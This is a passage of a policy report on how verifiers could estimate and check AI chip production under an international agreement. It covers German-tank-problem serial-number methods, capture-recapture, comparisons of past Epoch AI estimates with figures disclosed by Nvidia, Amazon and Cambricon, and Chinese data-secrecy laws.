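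Getting the chips will probably be the main obstacle under an agreement. Huawei sells its phones in shops, but a state can keep accelerators inside guarded data centers. TechInsights had its first results on the Ascend 910C by August 2025 (TechInsights, 2025), but China has since taken measures against the firm. A verifier would also want a second laboratory to repeat important findings. SemiAnalysis's new laboratory helps, although both firms give most of their detailed results only to paying clients.

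Counterfeiters can change the outside of a chip or server much more easily than the inside. Smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers, according to a report by *The Information* that CSIS quotes. An inspector who checked only the labels would have concluded that no servers were missing. Nobody can change the transistor dimensions on a finished die to match another foundry's, but a seller can pass off an old chip as a new one. A state could also let laboratories buy old stock while keeping its newest chips out of reach, so a verifier needs to know where each sample came from.

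Genuine parts can mislead too. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies could unsolder and reuse the Samsung memory that reached them on non-functional chips. A laboratory that found this memory in an Ascend chip would correctly identify Samsung as the maker, but Samsung might never have sold it to Huawei.

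## Estimating production from serial numbers

A laboratory can find out who made a chip by cutting it open, but it can't find out how many others exist. The chip's serial number may be better evidence of the number made. If a company numbers its chips in order from 1 and a verifier finds number 50,000, the company has made at least 50,000. Allied analysts reasoned this way in the Second World War to estimate how many tanks Germany was building.

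### Markings on German equipment

In early 1943, a group at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. The group started with about 2,000 tires from crashed aircraft and North African supply dumps (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*). Each tire had its maker's name, a serial number, and code letters for the month and year. Some codes were easy to break. Phoenix's letters for January to December spelled FONIX HAMBURG, the firm's name and home city.

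Other Allied estimates put German output at 900,000 to 1.2 million tires a month. The estimate from the markings was 175,500 a month for early 1943, and German records later showed a monthly average of 186,100 for that year.

The group then collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured log books and repair records. The table compares its monthly estimates with those of conventional intelligence, which relied on spies, prisoners and prewar industrial data.

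| Month | Actual output, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The comparison slightly favors the serial-number estimates, because the embassy group made them after the conventional estimates of August 1942 and had more captured material. But the conventional estimates were at least four times actual production in every month, and hindsight alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

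In one case the group had only two tanks to examine. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies heard rumors that Germany was building many Panthers, a new model. The makers of the tires on the tanks' wheels numbered their molds from 1, and each mold left its number on the tires it produced. Among about 20 tires from one maker, the highest mold number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about three, so the analysts estimated that the maker had 80 molds. British manufacturers told them how many tires a mold could produce. From this they calculated that Germany could build 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, compared with a true figure of 276.

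### From the highest number to a total

The estimate of 80 molds follows a formula that the statistician Leo Goodman published in 1952:

N = m + m/k − 1

N is the estimated total, m is the highest number in the sample, and k is the sample size. For the molds, the estimate is 77 + 77/20 − 1 = 79.85, or about 80.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) derives the formula from the gaps between the observed serial numbers. A sample of k items whose highest number is m leaves m − k unseen numbers below m. These fall into k gaps, counting the one before the lowest observed number, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. The best guess is that the gap above m is about as long as the average gap.

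Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, give a stricter proof. If every item is equally likely to enter the sample, the probability that the highest number is m is:

P(m) = C(m − 1, k − 1) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all possible samples, and the numerator counts those that contain m and k − 1 smaller numbers. The average of m, weighted by these probabilities, is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the observed m and solving for N gives the formula.

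Suppose an inspector finds five chips numbered 312, 1,045, 1,890, 2,610 and 3,400. The estimate is 3,400 + 680 − 1, or 4,079 chips. Only the highest number and the size of the sample affect the result. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = (N − k)(N + 1) ÷ k(k + 2)

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is about 690 for these five chips, or 17 percent of the total. When N is much larger than k, the relative error is close to 1/(k + 1). Doubling the sample therefore roughly halves the error, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many observations.

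| Chips in the sample | Standard deviation, as a share of the total | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 20 × highest number |
| 5 | 17% | 1.82 × highest number |
| 10 | 9% | 1.35 × highest number |
| 20 | 5% | 1.16 × highest number |
| 100 | 1% | 1.03 × highest number |

The chance that all k serial numbers are m or lower is about (m/N)^k. Each upper limit is the value of N that makes this chance 5 percent.

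These errors are far smaller than those of the revenue and packaging methods, and the number of chips an inspector needs doesn't depend on how many exist. Suppose a state numbers a million chips in one series but declares 800,000. Each randomly chosen chip has a one-in-five chance of having a number above 800,000, so 14 chips give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Detecting an omission of only 1 percent would take 299 chips, as in the teardown example.

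A Bayesian version, which Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, sets out, gives a probability for every possible total. It starts with the analyst's beliefs before seeing any numbers. It then rules out totals below m and gives less weight to larger totals, because a high total makes any particular sample less likely. If all totals seemed equally likely at first, then:

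P(total above x) ≈ (m/x)^(k − 1)

For the five chips, this gives an even chance that the total exceeds about 4,040 and a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7,190. If the analyst also knew that the packaging line could not have made more than 5,000, the 7,190 figure would fall to about 4,790, but the result would no longer be an independent check on the packaging estimate.

### Drone numbers in Ukraine

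Analysts of the war in Ukraine use serial numbers to track Russia's production of Shahed attack drones. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) concludes from a fragment marked Ы421 that Russia had probably made at least 400 by October 2023. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Moscow ramps up Shahed drone production* (2024) compares wreckage numbered 2600 from February 2024 with wreckage numbered 11934 from December, which suggests that Russia made roughly 10,000 that year. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shoots Down Russia's 30,000th Shahed Drone* estimates that Russia made another 18,000 in the first seven months of 2025, or about 2,600 a month.

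A Ukrainian intelligence official gave a similar figure that September, saying that Russia could make up to 2,700 a month (Diakonov 2025, *Russia ramps up Shahed drone production to 2,700 per month*). But the two figures may share a source, since Ukrainian intelligence can examine the same wreckage.

As Espreso points out, the 2024 estimate holds only if Russia issued the numbers without gaps. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes two Russian-made variants that appeared in 2023 with different series letters, Ы and К, so anyone following only the Ы numbers would have missed the К drones.

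### The numbers on an AI chip

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI chip production based on serial numbers. Epoch AI, for example, bases its Nvidia figures on revenue and prices. AI chips do carry several identifiers, which Nvidia defines in the manual for its GPU management software. The last row of the table comes from Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*.

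| Identifier | What it identifies | Difficulty for counting |
|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | A circuit board, on a printed label and in software | Several GPUs on a board may share it |
| UUID | One GPU, in software only | Not on any label |
| Per-device identifier | One GPU, as a 64-bit value | Has room for far more values than there are chips |
| Chassis serial number | The chassis that holds the GPU | Counts chassis, not chips |
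| ECID | One die, in tiny fuses on the silicon | Blackwell GPUs have two dies each |

Serial numbers can be unique without being sequential. In a guide to finding serial numbers, Nvidia (2023) shows three from one computer: 1560220011008, 1560220012233 and 1565019031035. If Nvidia had numbered its GPUs consecutively from 1, the formula would give a production estimate of about 2.1 trillion GPUs.

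The digits probably combine several codes. In all six example numbers in the guide, the fourth to seventh digits could be a week and a year, such as 5019 for week 50 of 2019. But one of the six would then date from April 2019, and the guide lists its production date as April 2021, so this reading may be wrong or the example may be made up.

If it is right, two of the computer's boards, with serial numbers ending in 011008 and 012233, come from week 2 of 2020. If those six digits are a weekly count, the formula gives an estimate of about 18,000 boards for that week. But the count might include gaming cards, and two boards from one computer may well have come from the same delivery. An analyst would need hundreds of serial numbers with known production dates to work out the format, much as the London group did with tires. Some servers report a GPU's production date along with its serial number,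 which makes this easier.

Date codes are also necessary for estimating quarterly output, since a declaration covers a period and not everything a factory has ever made. An analyst could sort chips by date and estimate the range of numbers in each quarter. The first number of the quarter would usually be unknown, so Clark and colleagues' second formula applies:

N = s × (k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

Here s is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers in the sample. For the five chips in the earlier example, s is 3,088 and the estimate is 4,631. The typical error rises from 17 to 27 percent because both ends of the range are uncertain.

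The ECID is the hardest identifier to fake. According to Cankaya, someone can blow more of the fuses but can't set the identifier to a chosen value without opening the package and rebuilding part of the circuit, which laboratories can detect. Such identifiers often include the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector who could decode them might estimate the number of lots even if individual dies had no running number. But a count of dies can greatly overstate the number of finished accelerators, because dies can pile up when HBM or packaging is scarce. The London group made a similar mistake with the V-1 flying bomb. It used numbers on components to estimate that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had slowed assembly while component factories kept producing.

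### Where inspectors could find serial numbers

Data centers have by far the most chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit them to count chips and install cameras. The inspectors could also record serial numbers. Management software on many servers can list the serial numbers of installed GPUs, so inspectors could collect thousands in a day. Because the operator controls the software, they would need to check a random sample against the printed labels.

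Repair centers and resellers are easier for outsiders to reach, but their chips are not a random sample. Repair centers see more old and faulty chips, and resellers may get most of theirs from a few owners. The newest chips would be missing from both, so the highest serial number found would lag behind production. The London group had a similar problem with tires, because aircraft tires made up only 15 percent of production but almost 60 percent of its sample. It corrected for this by analyzing aircraft and truck tires separately.

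Data center samples can also be misleading, since the 72 GPUs in a rack may have neighboring serial numbers. One GPU from each of 14 randomly chosen racks is probably better evidence than a thousand from a single row of racks.

### Separate, scrambled and copied numbers

A sample of serial numbers measures only the series it comes from. The London group's first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had made at least 670 by mid-September 1944, when the true number was 1,900. Germany had numbered many early test rockets separately, and none of them fell on England or Belgium, where the Allies collected their samples. An estimate from chip serial numbers would likewise miss a hidden factory that used its own numbering and sent its chips only to guarded data centers.

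Estimates of parts production can sometimes reveal output that the main serial-number series misses. The group underestimated German assault gun production by 71 percent for 1942 because field teams had neglected to record the vehicles' markings. Its separate estimates of gun production were about right, but the analysts did not use them to correct the error. For AI chips, HBM might provide a similar check. Suppose a memory maker numbers its stacks in order and the declared chips need 8 million stacks, but the stack numbers on those chips run up to 10 million. The other 2 million stacks went somewhere else, and at eight per chip they would be enough for 250,000 B300s. The memory maker may have other customers, so the verifier would have to ask it where those stacks went.

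Gaps in the numbering, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If a company uses only every second number, the formula gives about twice the true total. German tank factories left gaps because they started each new model with a new block of 100 numbers. The group noticed this because 42 percent of its Mark II numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the last. If the factories always used every number in the first quarter of each block, they used about 60 percent of all Mark II numbers, and an estimate that ignored the gaps would have been about two-thirds too high.

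Manufacturers can also hide the order deliberately. *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* (2022) notes that companies now often generate serial numbers with formulas that mask this information. If a company picks numbers at random from a very large range, the highest number indicates the size of the range, not how many chips exist.

Copied serial numbers make estimates too low, because a factory that puts each number on two chips doubles its output without raising the highest number. Reuters' *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*, citing *The Information*, reports that smugglers have copied server labels and in some cases also changed the serial numbers in the operating system. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* adds that five people involved in smuggling said they had evaded inspections by the server maker Supermicro.

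In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over the alleged diversion of servers to China and described a more elaborate deception. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the group filled warehouses in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers. Before a government inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025. If the charges are true, the dummies would have misled inspectors about where the real servers were, but would have had little effect on a production estimate, since the stickers came from real servers.

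Random inspections are a poor way to find duplicate serial numbers. If 10,000 numbers each appear on two servers, an inspector who checks a random 1 percent of all servers can expect to see both copies of only one number. Checking 10 percent would reveal about 100. A central register would reveal every duplicate if the owners registered both servers.

### Counting without a sequence

When serial numbers are unique but random, an analyst can use capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. The analyst records one sample of chips, takes a second sample later, and counts how many chips appear in both:

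N = first sample × second sample ÷ chips in both

If two samples of 10,000 chips share 100, there are about a million chips in total. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the overlap, or 10 percent here. If the serial numbers were consecutive, a sample of ten chips would give about the same accuracy.

The two samples also have to be independent. Chips in data centers stay in place for years, so samples taken on two visits to the same buildings would share many chips, which would make the estimate far too low.

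Capture-recapture works better when a register replaces the first sample. Suppose a state has registered a million chips, and verifiers find 500 of its chips at resellers and repair centers. If 480 are on the register, the estimated total is 1,000,000 × 500/480, which suggests about 42,000 unregistered chips. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent range of roughly 23,000 to 61,000. As with ordinary serial number analysis, the second sample still can't include chips that never leave a secret data center.

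### Voluntary or required numbering

*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to oversee computing power, notes that most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers. A report described by The Next Web (2024) went further, suggesting a unique identifier on every chip and an international registry to track chips bound for AI supercomputers. Such a registry would need unique numbers, but they wouldn't have to be consecutive.

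As long as numbering is voluntary, a verifier can only use whatever pattern a company has chosen. The company can change it at any time, and will have a reason to once outsiders start publishing estimates. An odd or missing number proves nothing, because no rule specifies how chips must be numbered.

A treaty could require each factory to number the chips of each product in a separate series, starting at 1 each quarter. The factory should assign numbers only after the final test. Otherwise, if 5 percent of chips failed after receiving a number, a million numbers would represent only 950,000 usable chips. The factory would also have to account for any number it skipped. A declaration of 800,000 chips would then mean that no chip from that series and quarter has a number above 800,000, and anyone who found a chip with a higher number could prove the declaration wrong.

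Chipmakers would probably object that competitors and customers could estimate their sales too. They could print an encrypted number and give the key to the treaty's technical body, but other outsiders could then no longer check production independently. Since labels are easy to copy, the rules should also link each number to the identifiers of the dies inside. TSMC could publish a short code computed from its full list of die identifiers, which would reveal any later change to the list without disclosing its contents.

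Mandatory serial numbers could help expose a hidden factory, but only indirectly. Its operators would have to leave their chips unnumbered, invent numbers or copy real ones, and a single such chip that reached a reseller or a repair center could be evidence of a violation.

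## How accurate past public estimates have been

After the war, the London group could compare its estimates with German production records. Outsiders have no such records for AI chips, but chip companies sometimes disclose how many they have shipped.

The table compares several public estimates with the companies' own figures. A plus sign means the estimate was too high. Nvidia's figures came out before the estimates. The last row uses a count by the research firm IDC, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

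| Chips | Estimate | Published | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hoppers through October 2025 | Epoch AI: 4.3 million | January 2026 | 4 million (October 2025) | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwells through October 2025 | Epoch AI: 2.54 million | January 2026 | 3 million (October 2025) | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2s through 2025 | Epoch AI: 2.5 million | January 2026 | 1.4 million (February 2026) | +79% |
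| Cambricon Siyuan 590s in 2024 | Analysts: 25,000–26,000 | Undated | About 25,000, implied by the 2025 annual report | 0 to +4% |
| Cambricon chips in 2025 | IDC: about 116,000 | 2026 | 117,436 (2025 annual report) | −1% |

### Nvidia

Jensen Huang gave both Nvidia figures at a conference in Washington. The errors in Epoch AI's two estimates partly cancel out, so its total of 6.84 million GPUs is only 2 percent below Huang's seven million. In H100-equivalents, which count each Blackwell GPU as about 2.5, its total is 7 percent too low.

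The Hopper comparison is not an independent test, because Epoch AI knew Huang's figure and raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to it. According to Epoch AI's changelog for January 29, 2026, the code had been using higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

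Without the disclosure, the estimate would probably have been further off. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, while Huang put it at $100 billion. At $25,000 per chip, close to what most reports suggested for 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's revenue figure would imply about five million chips, a quarter more than Huang's count. Some of the revenue gap may be rounding, server parts, or sales of the L40, which the model excludes. But Epoch AI doubts that L40 sales came close to $20 billion, although one analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

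The Blackwell comparison is more informative because Epoch AI describes no similar adjustment and left the gap in place. Rounding can't explain the gap, since Huang counted six million dies, while 2.54 million GPUs with two dies each contain only 5.08 million.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At the 2025 Hopper price of $25,600, the 300,000 extra Hoppers in its estimate account for $7.7 billion. That would buy about 195,000 Blackwells, less than half of the 460,000 missing from the estimate.

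If prices were the whole explanation, the average Blackwell would have sold for about $33,000, compared with $39,000 in Epoch AI's model. Huang's forecast for the end of 2026 suggests a price above the model's. According to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), he expected $500 billion from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, or $50,000 per two-die GPU if he was again counting dies. But the forecast includes a newer generation and perhaps networking equipment, so it doesn't settle whether Blackwells sold for less than Epoch AI assumed.

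Press reports also disagree about which period the six million covers. CRN describes them as shipments "so far this year", while TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) says they shipped over the past four quarters. Epoch AI counts 201,000 Blackwells in the last quarter of 2024. If Huang's figure left those out, the estimate for the matching period was 22 percent too low.

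An earlier Nvidia figure was even easier to misread. Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported in March that Nvidia had already sold more than 3.6 million Blackwells that year to four cloud companies. Even if Huang was counting dies, at two per GPU, the 1.8 million GPUs would have cost about $67 billion at Epoch AI's B200 price. Nvidia had earned $11 billion from its first three months of Blackwell shipments, so Huang was probably counting orders. An analyst who treated those orders as deliveries would have wrongly concluded that a roughly accurate model was far off.

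### Why the Trainium2 estimate was 1.8 times too high

Amazon had not yet disclosed a total when Epoch AI published its first estimate in January 2026. Epoch AI started from two data centers in Project Rainier, a group of sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Amazon had said in October 2025 that Rainier contained nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates from satellite data and Amazon's statements that the data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 chips by the end of that year, and the one in Madison, Mississippi, had about 320,000.

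These sites held only part of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so the estimate also needed two shares:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

Epoch AI puts the first share at 70 to 85 percent, because SemiAnalysis had estimated that about 15 percent of Anthropic's capacity was older than the two sites. It puts the second at 60 to 90 percent and calls this a "rough guess". With 1.03 million chips at the sites, the total varies widely:

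| The sites' share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 1.35 million |
| 77.5% | 75% | 1.78 million |
| 70% | 60% | 2.46 million |

The January estimate of 2.5 million is close to the bottom row, and the true figure is close to the top row. Epoch AI may have used somewhat different inputs in January, but the calculation shows how a reasonable count of chips in two places can lead to a large error in the total, because the assumed shares alone change the result by a factor of 1.8.

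Some of the evidence available in October supported higher shares. Amazon said its Trainium2 business had grown 150 percent in one quarter, just as Rainier was coming online. If revenue multiplies by 2.5, at least 60 percent of the new total comes from growth. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user.

The count of chips at the sites may also have been too high. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting Anthropic to reach one million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Epoch AI treats one million as the plan for New Carlisle alone. If Jassy meant all of Anthropic's chips, and Anthropic had 75 percent of Amazon's total, that total would have been 1.33 million, only 5 percent below the figure Amazon later disclosed.

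On February 5, 2026, Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed". Its managers said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the date is five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests these ambiguities could add about 10 percent uncertainty. Even if the right figure was 1.54 million, the January estimate was still 62 percent too high.

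A production count would also include chips that Amazon had not yet received. Epoch AI projects about 390,000 Trainium2s for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, eight weeks of output in packaging and testing would be about 240,000 chips. Adding them to the 1.4 million gives 1.64 million, still far below 2.5 million.

A much older forecast, which Morgan Stanley made from CoWoS allocations in February 2025, came closer. It predicted that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. A SemiAnalysis chart suggests that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which would mean about 275,000 chips in 2024. The two years total 1.38 million, 2 percent below Amazon's figure. The match may be partly luck, because Morgan Stanley also forecast about 180,000 Trainium3s for 2025, and that chip became generally available only in December. But packaging data covers all customers, so using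 it doesn't require guessing Anthropic's share.

If Amazon's 1.4 million had been a treaty declaration, a verifier relying on the January estimate would have suspected 1.1 million hidden chips.

Other estimates of Amazon's chips can't be checked. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. (Inferentia is an older Amazon design.) Epoch AI now puts Trainium2 deliveries that year at about 300,000 and deliveries of the older chips at 200,000 to one million. Omdia's estimate could therefore be correct or as much as 2.6 times the true number, and Amazon has not disclosed a total for the older chips that would settle the question.

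Amazon's 2026 disclosure is less useful because the reported total isn't broken down by chip type. Converge Digest (2026) reports that the company deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the 12 months before its first-quarter results. Epoch AI's estimates for the four quarters to March 2026 add up to about 1.27 million Trainium2s. The other 830,000 or so could be Trainium3s or Nvidia GPUs, or Epoch AI's estimate could be too low.

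### Cambricon

The estimates for Cambricon look almost exact, but the 2024 comparison is partly circular. Cambricon's 2025 annual report says production grew 409.84 percent to 127,673 units, which implies 25,042 units in 2024 across all of its products. The same report implies that Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024, far more than it made. Epoch AI treats the 25,042 units as Siyuan 590 accelerators, partly because the number matches the analysts' estimates, and classifies the other 13,900 units sold as small edge chips. If some of the 25,042 were also edge chips, the analysts overestimated accelerator production.

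Another comparison supports the estimate. Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, accounted for 79.1 percent of its revenue in 2024. Separate reporting put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80 percent of the estimated total of 25,042.

Cambricon's chips were also easy to count. Cloud chips brought in almost all of its revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks nearly all of that came from one chip model, so an analyst needed only a reasonable price to estimate the number of chips.

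IDC's 2025 estimate of 116,000 is within about 1 percent of Cambricon's total sales, but 5 percent above the roughly 110,000 accelerators left after excluding edge chips. IDC may have started from Cambricon's own total, in which case the close match is little evidence that IDC can estimate sales accurately.

### Huawei

Huawei has not disclosed how many Ascend chips it makes, so outsiders can compare only the estimates with each other. These are for 2025:

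| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | No split | No split | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| IDC | No split | No split | 812,000 |
| Bloomberg | No figure | About 300,000 | No figure |

The highest total is four times the lowest, but the Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis figures could both be right. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have left out chips with foreign parts, and Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies. The two figures differ by 605,000 chips. If all of those were 910Cs, they would have needed about 1.2 million dies before packaging losses, well below the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei obtained.

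The Commerce figure would be the better comparison if China declared dies made in its factories, and SemiAnalysis's would be better if it declared finished accelerators packaged in China. An inspector who used the wrong figure could falsely accuse China of hiding 600,000 chips or fail to notice that many hidden ones.

Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's totals differ by only 15 percent, but the gap is 43 percent in H100-equivalents because SemiAnalysis expects many more 910Cs, the more powerful model. With Epoch AI's conversion rates, SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to about 552,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 386,000 for Bernstein's.

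The estimates also diverged for 2024. The *Financial Times* put 910B shipments at 200,000, the Chinese technology site 36Kr at about 400,000, and Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both at 450,000. For 2025, Epoch AI uses about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It prefers SemiAnalysis's higher 910C figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the other analysts. That is sensible, but the Trainium2 case shows that a detailed estimate can still be wrong.

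### Other chips without a disclosed count

Estimates for China as a whole vary too. IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese companies in 2025. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million high-end accelerators for 2026, up 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators for cloud data centers, and IDC's total probably includes less powerful cards.

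IDC's list also shows how much a count can miss by following only the best-known designers. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and Cambricon add up to about 910,000 chips, 740,000 fewer than IDC's total. According to Khaleej Times, Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000 cards, more than twice as many as Cambricon, but Epoch AI's sales dataset doesn't cover T-Head. These cards may make up a much smaller share of computing power than of chips. A declaration of chip counts would still have to include them if they met the treaty's definition of an AI chip.

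AMD is another possible gap. IDC estimates that AMD sold roughly 160,000 cards in China in 2025. Epoch AI writes in its methodology that it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped its MI308X in high volume. IDC's figure may include other AMD cards.

Revisions to estimates of Google's TPUs show how uncertain those estimates are. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly Google switched to newer models. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimated computing power rose by 36 percent. Epoch AI made the change after feedback from experts, not in response to a new company disclosure.

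Analysts also disagree about the price of the TPU v7. Epoch AI uses about $12,000, which matches *The Information*'s reporting, and another analyst estimates $13,000. But one semiconductor research firm puts the price at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same revenue. The disagreement matters more now that Google has moved to newer models. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, averaging 2.5 H100-equivalents each. A v7 equals about 2.3, so v7s and later chips probably made up most of the total.

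### Whether the intervals were wide enough

If 90 percent intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Epoch AI's January table gives intervals for each quarter, and adding up their limits gives a range for a longer period. For Hopper, that range is 3.64 million to 5.09 million, which contains Huang's four million. The upper limit for Blackwell is just below his three million.

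Adding up the limits assumes that every quarter's estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the quarterly errors were independent, some would cancel, and the Hopper interval would shrink to roughly 4.1 million to 4.6 million. It would exclude Huang's figure of four million too, though that figure is rounded. The right width is probably in between, because a wrong price affects several quarters at once but not every quarter equally.

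The January table gave no interval for Trainium2. In a note beside the figures, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that shipments in 2024 and 2025 exceeded two million, but that was wrong. Epoch AI has since published an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, calculated from the data-center evidence. The interval contains the correct figure, 1.4 million, but Epoch AI already knew that figure when it published the interval.

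If the Hopper interval counts as a success and the other two as misses, one of the three intervals contained the disclosed figure. If the intervals were independent and well calibrated at 90 percent, the chance of two or more misses would be less than 3 percent. Three cases are too few to measure calibration, and "relatively confident" may not mean 90 percent, but a verifier should probably assume more uncertainty than the published intervals show.

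The Huawei intervals can be compared only with other estimates. Added up over 2025, they run from 650,000 to 966,000 chips, a range that includes the totals from Bernstein, SemiAnalysis and IDC. But Bernstein's separate figures for the 910B and 910C both fall outside the intervals for those models. The ranges therefore depend heavily on Epoch AI's decision to trust SemiAnalysis on the product mix.

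### Disclosures come from the companies

All the disclosed figures come from the companies that sold or used the chips. No outsider counted Nvidia's four million Hoppers or Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s. Both companies had reason to impress investors but faced legal risks for misleading them. Nvidia, Amazon and Cambricon had no treaty limit to evade.

These comparisons therefore measure how well outsiders can estimate output when companies report honestly. A chipmaker helping its government hide production could understate both its sales revenue and its chip count. An estimate based on that revenue might then closely match the declaration even though both were too low.

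In March 2026, Epoch AI replaced its Trainium2 estimate with Amazon's figure, just as it had adjusted its Hopper prices after Huang's disclosure. Such revisions make sense for a public database that aims to give the best current number. But a verifier who adjusts a model to fit a declaration can no longer use that model to check the declaration, so verifiers should fix their estimate and its interval before the state reports.

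## Secrecy laws and withdrawn disclosures

Verifiers who commit to an estimate in advance still need new data every quarter, and several of their sources have become harder to use since 2021. Sometimes a law forbids sharing the information, and sometimes a company keeps it confidential to protect its business or stops publishing a figure it used to report. The reason matters for an agreement, because a government can waive its own secrecy law or order a listed company to publish, but a contract between a chipmaker and its customer binds both until they agree to an exception.

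### China's data laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which took effect on September 1, 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It also requires Chinese authorities to handle such requests under the treaties China has joined, so an AI agreement could create an approved channel. Without one, a packaging company that received a request for its delivery records would have to guess whether the treaty's technical body counted as a law enforcement agency.

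A revised Counter-Espionage Law then took effect on July 1, 2023. The old version dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence. The new one also covers other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests, but doesn't define them. Someone in China who asked SMIC's equipment suppliers about its 7 nm lines, as analysts do with TSMC's suppliers, couldn't be sure whether collecting the answers was legal. Before the revision took effect, Chinese authorities had already targeted the local offices of the consultancies Bain, Mintz and Capvision, according to media reports cited by BNN Bloomberg.

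Foreign access to Chinese databases shrank over the same period. Wind, China's leading financial data provider, told customers at the end of 2022 that it would restrict some business and economic data for users abroad. IAPP's *China's largest financial data provider restricts offshore access* links the change to a request from China's internet regulator and to data rules in force since September 2022. By May 2023 Wind had closed its corporate registry database to clients outside the mainland. The rest of its service continued as normal, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). Qichacha, another corporate database, began asking for a Chinese phone number in April. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) points out that this made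 it hard to check many US government reports, which had relied on Qichacha.

Corporate registries show who owns a company and what else the owners control. This helps analysts check whether declarations are complete, though registries contain little information about how many chips a factory makes. An analyst might use one to discover that an unknown buyer of chipmaking machines belongs to the same group as a declared foundry.

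Some restrictions have eased. In March 2024 the internet regulator relaxed its rules on sending data abroad, so companies no longer had to treat data as "important" unless the authorities had designated it as such.

### The listing of TechInsights

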